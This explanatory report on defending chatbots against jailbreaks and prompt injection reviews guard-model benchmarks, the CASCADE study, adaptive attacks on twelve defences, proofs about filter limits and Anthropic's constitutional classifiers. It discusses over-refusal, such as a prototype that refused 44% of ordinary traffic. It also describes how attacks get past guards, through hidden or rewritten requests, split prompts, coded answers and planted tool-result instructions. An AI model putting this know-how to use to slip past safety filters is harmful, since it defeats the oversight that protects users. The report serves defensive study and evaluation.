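| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public (estimate) | Harmful prompts caught, new (estimate) |
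|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three best guards did get much worse, but Llama Guard's 26-point drop came almost entirely from the change in the mix of prompts, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful ones in both sets. Its low score may partly reflect its design, because a jailbreak prompt that only instructs a model to drop its rules contains no request in any of its 14 categories.

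Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts and also flagged a third of the harmless ones, which isn't much better than guessing. Its small drop is therefore a poor reason to choose it, though Young suggests developers might do so.

That model also gave no verdict in 11.1% of its responses and instead answered the prompt as a chatbot would, sometimes with the harmful content it was supposed to detect. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did this 13.6% of the time. As with refusals by Anthropic's screen, the shop's code should block the message unless the guard model returns an explicit "safe".

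### The same number of tries for every attack

Young tested each guard alone. Luo and Han (2026) also tested guards in combination in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, using 19 attacks and 15 defences. They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same number of tries at each forbidden goal. The number ranged from 5 for simple templates to 80 for attacks in which a language model writes the prompts. An attack with several variants split its tries among them.

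More tries raised the success rate here too. When Luo and Han sent undisguised requests to Vicuna, a small open-weight model from 2023, they got harmful answers for 58% of the goals within 5 tries and 98% within 80.

They counted a goal as achieved if any try succeeded. If ASR is an attack's success rate without a defence and ASR′ its success rate with it, the defence's score is the average reduction over the set of attacks A:

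(1/|A|) × Σ (ASR − ASR′) / ASR

A defence that cuts one attack's success rate from 80% to 20% and another's from 8% to 2% scores a 75% reduction on both, so the average gives a weak attack as much weight as a strong one.

For the main tests, Luo and Han kept five attacks that had worked well on undefended models. Two used text optimised against other models, one restricted how the model could phrase its answer, one hid the request inside a harmless-looking task, and one used a language model to rewrite the request. They tested the attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5 with 100 forbidden goals. Both models are easy to jailbreak, so defences had plenty of room to make a difference.

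Luo and Han measured the loss in answer quality for ordinary users by having a language model compare each tested model's answers to everyday instructions with a reference model's answers. The quality score is the share of comparisons in which the tested model's answer was judged better, corrected for length. They averaged the change in this score over Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

| Defence | What it acts on | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
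|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder to behave responsibly | Message | 18.1% | −6.7% |
| Perplexity filter | Message | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Message | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Message | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | Message | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Answer | 67.0% | −4.1% |
| WildGuard | Answer | 70.8% | −6.8% |

The reminder is a few sentences that the application adds to the user's message. On GPT-3.5, it reduced the number of goals that one of the optimised attacks achieved from 94 to 3, but the attack that hid the request still achieved 98 of 100. Putting ten examples of refusals before the reminder raised the average reduction in attack success to 30.5% and lowered answer quality by 13.9%. Newer models probably follow such reminders better, but careful wording alone is still likely to stop some attacks and do almost nothing against others.

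Prompt Guard's results follow from its narrow definition of an attack. It stopped two of the five attacks completely but had no effect on the rewritten requests, which still succeeded for about 95 of 100 goals. Those requests fall outside the definition because they don't tell the model to ignore anything. Prompt Guard is also the only guard in the table that causes almost no loss of answer quality, which makes it an easy first layer to add.

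The perplexity filter is narrower still, blocking only text to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as the near-gibberish that some optimised attacks add to a request. It cut the number of goals on which one such attack succeeded from more than 90 to 1 or 2, but had no effect on the other four attacks.

### Whether two guards miss the same attacks

Llama Guard and WildGuard, each checking answers alone, left 33.0% and 29.2% of attack success in place. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would leave

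0.330 × 0.292 ≈ 9.6%

and so reduce attack success by about 90%. Luo and Han measured a reduction of 83.7%, which leaves 16.3%, so the guards miss some of the same attacks. Their detailed results show which ones. The percentages below are shares of the original success rate, averaged over Vicuna and GPT-3.5:

| Attack | Left by Llama Guard | Left by WildGuard | Left by both, if misses were unrelated | Left by both, measured |
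|---|---|---|---|---|
| First optimised text | 5% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Second optimised text | 16% | 18% | 3% | 10% |
| Restricted phrasing | 4% | 8% | 0.3% | 2% |
| Hidden request | 97% | 63% | 61% | 56% |
| Rewritten request | 43% | 39% | 17% | 11% |

The hidden request accounts for most of the gap. Llama Guard hardly affected it and WildGuard stopped little more than a third, so using both couldn't help much. Doing the multiplication separately for each attack and averaging the results gives 16.4%, almost exactly the measured figure. The match is partly luck, because the guards shared more misses than expected on the first three attacks and fewer on the rewritten requests.

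A second guard is therefore most useful when it stops attacks the first one misses, even if it performs poorly on average. The perplexity filter and Prompt Guard together would reduce attack success by about 63% if their misses were unrelated. The measured reduction was 69.6%, because the filter stops the near-gibberish that often gets past Prompt Guard. But the filter also raises the loss of answer quality from 0.8% to 9.1%, so the shop might do better to pair Prompt Guard with something else.

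### The recommended combinations

Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different needs. The delays are for Llama 3.1 8B on an H100.

| Combination | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on messages | 86.7% | −9.6% | −0.02 seconds | 7.1 billion |
| Balanced: Prompt Guard 2 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b on messages, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds | 35.1 billion |
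| Strongest: the balanced set, with a reminder and a third guard on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds | 43.1 billion |

The light combination adds no delay, probably because the main model doesn't answer the messages that the guards block. In the strongest combination, most of the delay comes from the extra guard, GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning, like gpt-oss-safeguard. Moving from the balanced combination to the strongest cuts attack success from 5.4% to 2.6% but adds 1.7 seconds to every customer's wait.

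Memory is less of an obstacle than the parameter counts suggest, since a single 80-gigabyte chip could hold all three models in the balanced set. At two bytes per parameter, WildGuard needs 14 gigabytes and Llama Guard 3 needs 16. Adding 16 for gpt-oss-safeguard brings the total to about 46 gigabytes, plus working space. A small company would still find it expensive to keep the chip running all day.

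The averages hide large differences between attacks, and an attacker will look for the one that works. Against the light combination, rewritten requests achieved 43 of the 100 goals on Vicuna and 57 on GPT-3.5. Against the balanced set, the hidden request achieved 20 and 16. No attack achieved more than 7 against the strongest combination, which is a better reason to use it than its average gain of three points.

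Small differences between combinations mean little. The two guards on messages in the balanced set stopped one optimised attack completely when used alone, but the same attack achieved 3 of 100 goals when two more guards checked the answers. An extra guard can't let through a message that an earlier one has blocked, so the difference must be an error or noise in the measurements.

### The repeat on newer models

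Luo and Han then tested the three combinations on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, using 200 forbidden goals that mostly didn't overlap with the first 100. The strongest combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini, the balanced one by 92.3% and 96.1%, and the light one by 90.4% and 84.8%. The recommended combinations therefore also worked on models that weren't used to choose them, though the five attacks were the same.

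They also sent 250 harmless requests that sound harmful, such as a question about a fictional character's credit card. Without guards, neither model's application rejected any of them. The light combination blocked 1.2% on both models, and the other two combinations blocked between 7.2% and 8.0%.

The light combination blocked the fewest borderline requests but reduced answer quality the most, by 6.3% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.1% on Gemini. These results are hard to reconcile because its two guards only block messages and never change an answer. The loss should therefore come from ordinary instructions that they blocked, perhaps as many as one in ten. The correction for length may have distorted the score. Developers could measure how many ordinary messages the combination would stop by running it without blocking.

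### How far the results carry over

Every attack in CASCADE was a single message, so the study didn't test attacks that build up over a conversation or instructions planted in reviews. Some attacks tried many variants, but nobody redesigned any attack to get past a particular guard. Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models, so they may have left out weaker attacks that are good at fooling guards.

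Most of the evidence comes from old models. Luo and Han left out the strongest commercial models because their built-in protections had already brought attack success close to zero in trial runs. These guards would add little protection against such attacks for developers who use those commercial models. They would be more useful to developers running a small model of their own.

An automated judge decided which attacks had succeeded, and it agreed with the two researchers' labels on 82% of answers from undefended models and 90% from defended ones. Agreement on typical answers was probably higher, because the researchers deliberately took some of the sample from experiments with doubtful labels. But repeated tries magnify false successes. If the judge wrongly counted 1% of failed attempts as successes, an attack that never worked would appear to achieve 55% of its goals within 80 tries at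 each. A guard that blocked those attempts would get credit for stopping attacks that had already failed.

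## Attackers who adapt: tests of twelve defences and proofs about filters

The best combination of guards in CASCADE cut attack success by 97.4%, but this was a fixed test, and nobody had adapted the attacks to the guards. A determined attacker learns from a refusal, changes the message and tries again.

Years ago, image-recognition researchers kept publishing defences against slightly altered pictures that fool a classifier, and other researchers regularly broke those defences with variants of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that people who build defences for language models have overlooked the lesson that a defence should be tested against attacks adapted to it. Most test against an old collection of attacks, or run a general-purpose automated attack without fitting it to the defence.

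### Twelve defences, tested again

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, using whichever method seemed most likely to work against each. In every automated method, a program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored the results and used the scores to propose better ones. More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition.

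| Defence | How it works | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text to separate trusted from untrusted | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds optimised wording to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model against injections | 100% |
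| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against injections | 96% |
| Protect AI's detector | Filters text | Above 90% |
| Prompt Guard | Filters text | Above 90% |
| Model Armor | Filters text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text disrupts a dummy task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

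Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign's was 2% on a fixed test, and Nasr and colleagues measured rates as low as 1% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching before switching to adaptive attacks.

The Spotlighting result applies imperfectly to Microsoft's product, because Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks trusted text with special tokens, while Microsoft re-encodes the untrusted document. Both versions rely on the model to treat marked text differently, so a developer has little reason to expect Microsoft's to do much better.

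PIGuard's 71% is the lowest figure in the table, but this doesn't establish that it is the strongest of the twelve defences, because they were tested on different tasks. According to WashU's *Model developed in Zhang lab recognized by Mozilla* (2026), PIGuard also came top in a large comparison of open-source guardrails by Mozilla AI. Even so, it failed against most of the adaptive attacks.

On a selected set of scenarios and defences, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors as a group succeeded every time. This comparison somewhat favours the people, because the group succeeded if any one member did.

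### Conditions that favoured the attackers

Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken. They left the question of how little computing power an attack needs for later work. In their view, a defence that a cluster of GPUs can break in 24 hours offers no real security.

In the automated tests of the four filters, the attacking program also received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each try, which helps a great deal. If the score falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the attacker can tell that the last change was an improvement, while a customer of the garden shop would see two identical refusals. But hiding the score isn't enough, because anyone can download Prompt Guard and read its scores, and the competitors succeeded in every case with only limited feedback.

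The attackers in these tests could also fail repeatedly without losing an account. A shop that bans customers after a few flagged messages is harder to attack than any system tested, at least for someone who has to practise on the shop itself.

Nasr and colleagues concede that filters are easy to add and block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. They don't expect stricter thresholds to stop the rest. Many of the successful injections contained no obviously harmful content or clear attempt to override the user, so a filter that caught them would also block many ordinary documents.

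### Adaptive tests in 2026

Later tests confirm the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks, but its size varies. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best fixed attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. With a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign had done well against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks on them succeeded up to 50% of the time. These rates are well below those in the 2025 study, probably because the models and attackers differed. An adaptive success rate depends on the attacker as well as the defence, so a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

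Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured this directly in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Their team at Google DeepMind includes three people who wrote the 2025 study. By autumn 2026, recent Gemini models had almost perfect scores against injections that people had written for an earlier public competition. The team wanted to know whether those scores meant the problem was solved.

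They built 100 scenarios in which a model carries out a task for a user and reads a tool result containing a planted instruction. The instruction asks for an unrelated but usually harmless action, such as logging someone's blood pressure while booking a tutoring session. Using harmless actions lets the test measure whether the model obeys text it shouldn't, separately from whether it recognises dangerous actions. The attackers were 16 AI agents that shared notes and had a combined 320 tries per scenario.

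| Model under attack | Scenarios broken by Gemini 3.8 Flash in 150 tries | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries | Scenarios broken by Gemini 4 Argon in 320 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27% | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0% | 13% | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 97% | 99% | 99% |

A developer who had tested Gemini 4 Argon only with the weaker attacker would have concluded that it was immune. The last two columns also suggest that the attacker learned as it went. If its chance of success had stayed the same on every try, it would have gone from breaking 13% of scenarios in 150 tries to about 26% in 320. It broke 34%, although with only 100 scenarios some of the difference could be luck. In Anthropic's tests of repeated attempts, by contrast, success rates were lower than independent tries would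 give.

Google's researchers ran the attacking Gemini models without their usual safety classifiers, an advantage real attackers lack because outsiders can't switch those classifiers off. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, broke only about 3% of the scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries. The researchers also switched off Google's external injection defences for the models under attack. In a smaller test with those defences on, GLM-5.3 broke 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 25 tries. Those scenarios had openly harmful goals, so the result isn't directly comparable.

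Attackers can also adapt over the course of a conversation. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and then with attacks that continued over several turns. Attack success rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for the longer attacks. The ranking of the models also changed, so a buyer who compared them on single messages might not have picked the one that best resists longer attacks.

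The defences that have survived adaptive attacks don't depend on a model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of nine defences against an AI attacker that tried to extract secrets from applications. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A check in ordinary code, which inspected each answer before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check suits this task because a developer knows which secrets to look for, but nobody can list every sentence that might help someone build a weapon.

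Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, tested Progent, a system that checks each of a model's tool calls against fixed rules. Progent cut the average success rate of injections from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack they designed specifically against Progent had a success rate of only 2.6%. They tested a small, weak model with one handwritten attack and say a stronger, optimised attack might still work. The result fits the advice to put refund limits in ordinary code, but it's only slight evidence that such limits hold against a skilled attacker.

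### When filters stop most attacks but not most attackers

The results on filters from CASCADE and the 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues seem to conflict because the two studies measured different attackers, and a filter can do well against one and badly against the other. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks kept working even when several guardrails were combined.

Suppose the garden shop receives 1,000 attacks a year. Customers copy 990 of them from the internet, and the other 10 come from people who adapt until something works. If the shop's filters stop 95% of the copied attacks and 10% of the adaptive ones, they stop about 94% of all attacks. The shop could truthfully report that figure even though 90% of the adaptive attacks would succeed.

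Whether that matters depends on what the attacker gets. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a lower limit for the expected loss per request:

α × σ × λ

Here α is the share of requests that come from an adaptive attacker, σ is that attacker's chance of success and λ is the smallest loss from a success. If 10 of the shop's million requests in a year are adaptive attacks and each success costs a £50 refund, the shop loses about £450 that year. For a model that can give useful help with a biological weapon, λ could be so large that no level of average accuracy on ordinary traffic would make up for it.

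Evidence from real attackers makes even the modest case for filters less certain. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, studied records that attackers had left behind while using AI and found that most had persuaded models to comply without sophisticated techniques. These records probably underrepresent people who gave up after a refusal, and many requests for hacking help look like ordinary programming. Still, the built-in refusals of a rented model may not stop every amateur.

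### Vassilev's proof

Tests of existing filters can't show whether a better one would withstand attacks. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, tried to answer this mathematically in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026). He concludes that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will defeat them.

In the version he posted in 2025, Vassilev starts with an ideal AI system that accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power. A policy forbids some of those prompts, and there must be infinitely many forbidden ones because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by adding a harmless sentence. He treats guardrails as checkers, programs that accept a statement only if they can verify a proof of it.

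The argument then follows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which concerns the shortest program that can print a given text. A short program can print "ab" a million times. For a million random characters, the program has to contain more or less the whole text. Vassilev considers statements of this form, where x is a forbidden prompt and n is a number:

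"Every program that outputs x is longer than n bits."

Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

Now suppose the checker could verify a proof of one of these statements. A program could then search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first prompt for which the checker accepted a proof. Its instructions take up a fixed number of bits, c, and writing down n takes about log₂ n more, so its length is roughly

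c + log₂ n

If c is 10,000 and n is 1,000,000, the program is about 10,020 bits long, but it prints a prompt that supposedly needs a program of more than 1,000,000 bits. This contradiction means that for large n the checker cannot verify any such statement, even though infinitely many are true.

The argument works up to this point, but Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. The checker can't prove how long a program must be to print the prompt, but a filter can block the prompt without that proof. For example, a filter that blocks every message containing the word "explosive" will block a message with a million random characters after that word.

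The proof also relies on a program that can list the forbidden prompts, which comes close to assuming the perfect filter whose existence is in question. Vassilev defines the forbidden prompts as those that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition the policy blocks every prompt in his argument.

Taken literally, the conclusion is false, because no prompt gets past a filter that blocks everything. No one can jailbreak the version of the shop's help page that offers 3,000 menu combinations with stored answers, either. A valid theorem of this kind must require that the filter also lets harmless requests through.

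Vassilev gives a second proof for real systems, whose prompts have a maximum length. This proof has the same gap as the first. It also has another problem, because a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a table listing the right verdict for each would be a perfect filter. Nobody could build that table, since even a 300-character message with 100 possible characters in each position allows 10⁶⁰⁰ combinations, but this obstacle is practical and unrelated to incompleteness.

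### What a perfect filter would need

Amer and colleagues prove a narrower theorem that does include both requirements. If a model could produce any text, decidable policies are the only ones that a filter can enforce without ever missing a forbidden output or blocking a permitted one. A policy is decidable if some algorithm can always tell correctly whether an output is permitted. If the policy is undecidable, every filter makes infinitely many mistakes.

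If an application bans programs that do damage when run, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the ban applies. Suppose someone adds an instruction to delete the user's files to the end of a harmless program. The new program does damage only if the original one eventually finishes, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contains a similar result and adds that no finite blacklist can cover all the dangerous programs.

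The exceptions are useful to developers. A list of banned phrases is decidable, and so is any policy for outputs of limited length, though only in principle. A monitor that can see and stop every action can perfectly enforce a ban on specified actions. The shop's refund tool does this by rejecting any payment over £50, whatever the customer has persuaded the model to request.

Infinitely many mistakes may also be harmless if they concern outputs that nobody asks for. Amer and colleagues show that, however often each output comes up, a filter that allows only a finite list of approved outputs could block everything forbidden while wrongly blocking as small a share of permitted outputs as the developer likes. The theorem doesn't provide the list, but the shop's prewritten help articles are a short list of approved outputs that staff can check by hand.

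### Filters that are faster than the model

Vassilev allows the filter unlimited computing power, but developers usually give the filter less than the model it guards, choosing a small screening model to save time and money. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones.

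The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but which take a long time to solve. In the best-known kind, the solver starts with a number a, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after dividing by N, the product of two secret primes:

a^(2ᵗ) mod N

With a = 2, t = 10 and N = 77, the solver squares 2 ten times in a row, modulo 77, and gets 16. The puzzle's maker has a shortcut because they know that 77 is 7 × 11. They divide the exponent, 2¹⁰ = 1,024, by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and get a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use very large primes and a very large t. Extra computers don't help the solver much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before.

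Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves time-lock puzzles hidden in its prompts. An attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to solve it but the filter doesn't, so the filter can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles are as slow to solve as cryptographers believe.

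This argument has no gap like Vassilev's, but it proves less about the models people use. It shows only that such a model exists, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. A customer who hides a puzzle in a question about hedge trimmers won't make the garden shop's chatbot spend an hour squaring numbers. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) is therefore too strong. However, Ball and colleagues point out that flaws that looked artificial have led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016.

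This theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. But such a filter would cost about as much to run as the model, and someone would have to make sure the filter was safe too.

A second theorem shows that even an output filter that runs for longer than the model can't detect harmful outputs when the harm is hard enough to judge. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. The harm is clearly easy to recognise when a chatbot asks for a card number.

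### Making an attack cost more than it is worth

Neither proof shows how hard it is to find a prompt that works on a real model. Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't include a method for finding one, which leaves defenders room to harden their systems. NIST quotes him describing the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". His advice is sensible even if his proof is wrong. He recommends that companies constantly search for new attacks themselves, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

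A simple model shows what each measure can do. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, the first success costs c/p on average. If the attacker can then reuse the method k times and gains V each time, the attack pays when

c/p < k × V

Suppose the shop had left refunds entirely to its chatbot, each attempt cost the attacker 5p and 1% of attempts succeeded. The first £50 refund would cost the attacker about £5. If the shop banned every account after three failures and a new account cost £3, each attempt would cost about £1.05 and the first success about £105. One refund would no longer cover that, but three would, so the shop would have to notice and fix the weakness quickly. Limiting refunds in code reduces V and may make the attack pointless.

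An attacker planning to plant a review can avoid most of these obstacles by practising on a rented copy of the same model, where the shop can't see the failures or ban anyone. Vassilev also warns that an attack found in one company's system soon turns up in others with the same weakness, which raises k for reasons the shop can't control.

Making an attack take more resources than it is worth deters people who want money. It's less reliable against a government or a terrorist group, which may value the result more than any resources a company can force it to spend. Deterring these groups means making an attack take more resources than they have, which is much harder.

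The effort needed to break a defence also changes over time. Replacing Gemini 3.8 Flash with Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker raised the share of scenarios broken from 27% to 66% in the same number of tries, so a margin that is safe now may not be safe in a year. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of 1Password, recommends running a set of attacks automatically whenever a developer changes the model or its prompt, according to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*. These tests can show that a change has weakened the application, but the attacks in them don't adapt to its defences. To estimate the effort a new attack would take, the shop would need testers who do adapt, and a record of how many attempts, accounts and hours they needed for their first success.

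## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers and the bounties on breaking them

Anthropic defends some of its models against jailbreaks with a set of filters called constitutional classifiers. It paid outsiders to attack successive versions and reported how many attempts and hours the attacks took. Anthropic runs the filters itself, so developers who use a protected model get them automatically and can't adjust them.

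### From written rules to a trained filter

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. It starts with a "constitution", which here means two lists of content in plain English. One list covers what the filters should block, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and the other covers what they should pass, such as high-school chemistry, the safe storage of household chemicals and gardening advice.

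The constitution for chemical weapons also lists making bombs, counterfeiting money and running phishing scams as content the classifiers should let through. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help with these either, but it leaves them to other safeguards so that the classifiers can specialise.

A language model that was never trained to refuse then turns the lists into training examples by writing questions on every listed subject, with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any refusals. The researchers produce more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary questions and answers from contractors to reduce false alarms. When a new threat appears, they can edit the lists and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

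Anthropic uses the examples to train two classifiers, both language models. The input classifier checks the user's prompt. It also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the main model, because a coded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier scores the answer after every token. Each score estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the score crosses a threshold. In a test on 10,000 synthetic attacks, the system stopped the answer too late in about 1% of cases. OpenAI's moderation scores, by contrast, arrive too late to stop a streamed answer.

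### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Sharma and colleagues protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of the classifiers and invited 405 people through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties, to attack it. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a single method that got detailed answers to all ten. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high for detail as answers from an unprotected model.

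Over two months, 183 people took an active part. The average estimate of their total effort was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually cites the cautious end of that range, more than 3,000 hours.

None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unprotected model gives, no report answered more than five. Many of the best reports exploited the grader more than the classifiers, for example with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the expected points.

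The prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's chat site. No company could sell a chatbot that refused that often, so those hours of testing provide little evidence about a usable product.

Sharma and colleagues then built a lighter version from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and limited it to chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of the 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations in the sample, which was not a statistically significant increase. Computation rose by 23.7%.

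The classifiers wrongly refused harmless chemistry questions more often than average. Covering more subjects also seems to increase false alarms. The improved classifiers wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic with the prototype's broader constitution.

Some of the synthetic attacks were designed to get past classifiers, but the test used a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic soon ran tests with attackers who could adapt their methods.

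### A week open to the public

In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The company's post about the work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people passed at least the first question and that they spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats.

Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and adapt the method for some other questions. It paid the four participants $55,000 in total.

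The total of 3,700 hours is less impressive than it sounds, because it averages only about 11 hours per person. The four winners each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), so most participants must have stopped well short of the time any winner needed. A hundred people who each give up after 10 hours add 1,000 hours to the total, but their attempts are little evidence of what one person can do in 50. It would be more useful to know how many people worked for at least 30 hours and what share of them succeeded.

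Some conditions helped the attackers. An automated grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though on a live service it could fix weaknesses and investigate people who kept triggering them.

The result may also overstate how well the classifiers would protect a real deployment. Anthropic warns that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller than those in the challenge and were meant to raise fewer false alarms, so they might be easier to beat.

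Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because it expects someone without expertise to need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a project of 50 steps, all of which must succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time with an unprotected model's full answer and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their most successful participant, they also assume that an attacker gets the full answer 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. The chance of completing the project is then

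without classifiers: 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

with classifiers: (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5)⁵⁰ = 0.77⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0002%

The model shows why partial protection can be valuable, but it's a poor estimate of the risk. Its success rates are assumptions, and a real person whose step failed would ask another question and try again.

### Judging the answer together with the question

In the 2025 design, one classifier read only the prompt and the other only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two classes of attack that exploited this separation. Some attackers split a forbidden request across harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier missed. Others got the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt, which the output classifier never received.

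These attacks also make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model even less.

Their solution was an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt, then checks the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is writing the answer. To compare the designs, they again paid people to attack them with eight questions. They counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the 2025 design and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier, which is about half the rate. The new classifier cost 50% more to run because it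 used a larger model to check answers.

### The arithmetic of two stages

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a better one. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share f of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

c₁ + f × c₂

Suppose the better classifier costs $300 per million exchanges. The first-stage classifier was about a third of the size, so it would cost $100, and it passed on about 10% of traffic:

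$100 + 0.10 × $300 = $130

This is 43% of the cost of sending everything to the better classifier. Most customers whose exchanges are passed on never notice, because the second stage clears those exchanges. The first stage can therefore raise many more false alarms than a filter that blocks messages itself.

A cascade gives up some protection in return. An attack succeeds if it gets past either stage, whereas it has to get past every guard when each can block on its own, as in CASCADE's combinations. If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first threshold low enough to send the vast majority of known attacks to the second stage. Attackers found 5 high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, about the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

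In the example, $100 of the $130 goes on the first stage, so any large further saving has to come from there.

### Linear probes

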